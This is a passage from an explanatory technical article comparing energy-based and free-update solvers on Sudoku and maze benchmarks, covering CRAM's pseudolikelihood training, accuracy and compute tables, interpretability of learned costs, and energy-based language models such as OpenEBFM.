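For example, a row of three cells must contain the digits 1, 2 and 3, and K is 1 when two cells hold the same digit and 0 otherwise. If the first cell is a given 1 and the other two start as 1 and 3, the first two cells clash and E = 1. Changing the middle cell to 3 would make the last two cells clash instead, so E would still be 1. Changing it to 2 solves the row and gives E = 0.

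To learn these costs, CRAM takes a solved puzzle and asks how much worse it would get if one cell changed. Suppose that a repeated digit costs k. In the solved row (1, 2, 3), changing the middle cell to 1 or 3 creates one clash either way, so the model gives the correct digit the probability

1 / (1 + 2e⁻ᵏ)

This probability is 33 percent for k = 0 and 91 percent for k = 3. Training raises it for every unknown cell in the example puzzles. Training also includes a small penalty on nonzero costs, which removes costs that the examples don't support.

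This method, pseudolikelihood, never runs the search during training, so it needs no second derivatives. Training on Sudoku-Extreme took 42 milliseconds. When Hoover and colleagues instead trained the same energy by differentiating through ten descent steps, it solved only 48.8 percent of the test puzzles after about five hours. Much of the disadvantage usually attributed to energies therefore comes from training them by differentiating through the search.

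On a new Sudoku, CRAM runs four searches from random boards, changing one cell at a time, with some randomness so that a search can escape a poor arrangement. It stops when any board's energy is at or below a threshold fitted to the training solutions.

### Accuracy, size and speed

Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM and seven looped models three times each and compared them on the same graphics processor. The tables include both energy solvers and four models with free updates. Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) trains a free update to settle at correct answers, and Tiny Recursive Message Passing (TRMP) is the most accurate of the four.

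Sudoku-Extreme:

| Solver | Update | Parameters | Solved | Training time | Billions of operations per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Free | 27 million | 54.62% | 1.2 hours | 220 |
| TRM | Free | 5 million | 85.73% | 2.5 hours | 411 |
| EqR | Free | 5 million | 99.49% | 2.0 hours | 211,000 |
| TRMP | Free | 32,800 | 99.87% | 9.0 hours | 4,570 |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Energy | 1.8 million | 99.85% | 2.8 hours | 337 |
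| CRAM | Energy | 7,700 | 99.996% | 0.04 seconds | 2.02 |

Maze-Unique, in which each 30-by-30 maze has exactly one path between two points (± gives the standard deviation over the three runs):

| Solver | Update | Parameters | Solved | Training time | Billions of operations per maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Free | 27 million | 39.97 ± 33.90% | 7.1 hours | 3,010 |
| TRM | Free | 6.8 million | 92.23 ± 13.37% | 15.6 hours | 3,840 |
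| EqR | Free | 263,800 | 93.00% (published) | 7.2 hours | 116,000 |
| TRMP | Free | 60,700 | 99.23 ± 0.31% | 7.6 hours | 18,000 |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Energy | 1.8 million | 89.80 ± 6.35% | 2.0 hours | 19,300 |
| CRAM | Energy | 18 | 100% | 0.13 seconds | 0.0008 |

Descending an energy did not reduce accuracy on Sudoku. The Energy-Based Reasoner nearly matched TRMP's accuracy with about a fourteenth of the computation per puzzle, though it has far more parameters.

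On the mazes, however, the Energy-Based Reasoner averaged 89.8 percent, less than TRM's 92.2 percent, and used five times as many operations per maze. TRM's average understates how well it usually did. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a spread as wide as TRM's is possible only if two of its three runs solved almost every maze and the third solved about 77 percent. Neither solver had settings designed for Maze-Unique, because Hoover and colleagues reused the ones each team had published for another maze collection, Maze-Hard. Three runs each are too few to show that free updates are better at mazes, but the result is evidence against a general claim that solvers with energies perform better.

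Free updates also had reliability problems. When Hoover and colleagues ran EqR three times from its published code, it solved 100, 99.6 and 0 percent of the mazes, so the table gives the published figure instead.

Energy-Based Reasoners reports 87.4 percent on Maze-Hard from a single attempt, compared with 85.3 percent for TRM and 86.7 percent for another free-update model. A maze can have many shortest paths, but the benchmark accepts only one labelled path per maze. When any shortest path counts as correct, the Energy-Based Reasoners score rises to 94.07 percent.

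CRAM's lead is weaker evidence about energies in general than it appears from the tables. Its pairwise costs can represent these puzzles exactly, and for the mazes its designers also specified that only nearby cells interact and that the same costs apply everywhere. TRM has no such structure built in. The Energy-Based Reasoner is a fairer comparison with TRM because the two networks are so similar.

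### What each energy shows

CRAM's Sudoku weights can be read as the rules of the game. Hoover and colleagues didn't specify which cells share a row, column or box, but in every training run the model learned a positive penalty for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that do, and set all other penalties to zero. An inspector could find a missing rule by checking whether any of these pairs lacks a penalty.

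The 18 maze costs are also readable, but predicting what the solver will return requires knowing the starting board and the permitted moves as well. On every maze that the team checked during development, an empty board, with no path marked, had a lower energy than the correct path, so the correct path was not the minimum. CRAM finds the path because it starts with every open cell marked and erases one dead end at a time until no single change lowers the energy.

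An Energy-Based Reasoner's energy scores hidden vectors, which people can't judge, but it is still useful. On Sudoku, solved boards ended at lower energies than unsolved ones, and choosing the lowest-energy answer from several candidates almost always gave a correct one if there was one. The stopping rule worked less well on other tasks. On Maze-Unique, the gradient stayed large even at correct answers, so they weren't stationary points of the energy.

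Because this energy is a sum over cells, its designers could also diagnose one fault. On Maze-Hard, path cells made negative contributions in an early version, so a long detour could have a lower energy than a short route. The designers changed the formula to rule out negative contributions. Path cells then contributed more than other open cells, which discouraged detours.

### How far the puzzle results reach

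Hoover and colleagues warn against reading much into these benchmarks. A CRAM energy with values set by hand, only one of them distinct and nonzero, solved every Sudoku in the test set, and one with three such values solved every maze. A high score therefore shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Hoover and colleagues expect CRAM's simple energy to do poorly on ARC-AGI, a benchmark where a solver must work out the rule behind a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

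The mazes in Maze-Hard contain loops, so a solver has to compare distances to the goal. CRAM solved none of them because its energy has nowhere to store a distance. After the team added a layer of hidden values that shrink with each step away from the goal, CRAM solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes with 29 parameters. However, the team designed that layer knowing that distance was the missing quantity, and they describe learning such quantities without that knowledge as an open problem.

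### Energy-based language models

Language models provide evidence at a larger scale, though it is harder to interpret. Gladstone and colleagues report that their Energy-Based Transformers improved up to 35 percent faster than a standard transformer as data, model size or computation increased. This figure compares rates of improvement, so the model that improves faster can still perform worse at every size tested.

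*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained energy-based language models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. For each prediction, the model starts with a random hidden vector, takes a gradient step to lower a learned energy and then predicts the next token from the text and the adjusted vector. At the largest size, the energy-based models beat ordinary GPT models trained on the same data. Their average accuracy on 19 question-answering tasks was 44.7 percent against GPT's 39.8 for one training collection, 43.9 against 39.5 for another and 40.3 against 36.1 for a third. At the smallest size, GPT was slightly ahead for one of the three collections.

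These comparisons use equal amounts of training text but not equal computation. The energy model processes an extra vector for every token and has to calculate the energy's gradient before it can make a prediction. Pu and colleagues show how their own model improves at fixed computation budgets but don't plot GPT at the same budgets. They also don't test an unconstrained update of the hidden vector in place of the gradient step. The gains could therefore come from the extra processing rather than from the energy.

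The model also takes only one descent step, from random noise, so the energy's minimum may be a poor guide to its predictions. NRGPT takes several steps, and researchers can follow how each token's energy changes. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) treats this sequence of energy values as a summary of how the model processes a word. The sequence is easy to record, but unlike CRAM's costs, it isn't a rule that someone could check.

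Second derivatives limit the size of these models. The software that splits a large model across many processors doesn't yet handle such derivatives efficiently, so the largest model of Pu and colleagues had to fit in the memory of a single processor. CRAM's training method avoids the problem, but it requires the correct value of everything that the energy scores. Those values are available for each cell of a solved puzzle, but no collection of text includes them for a hidden vector.
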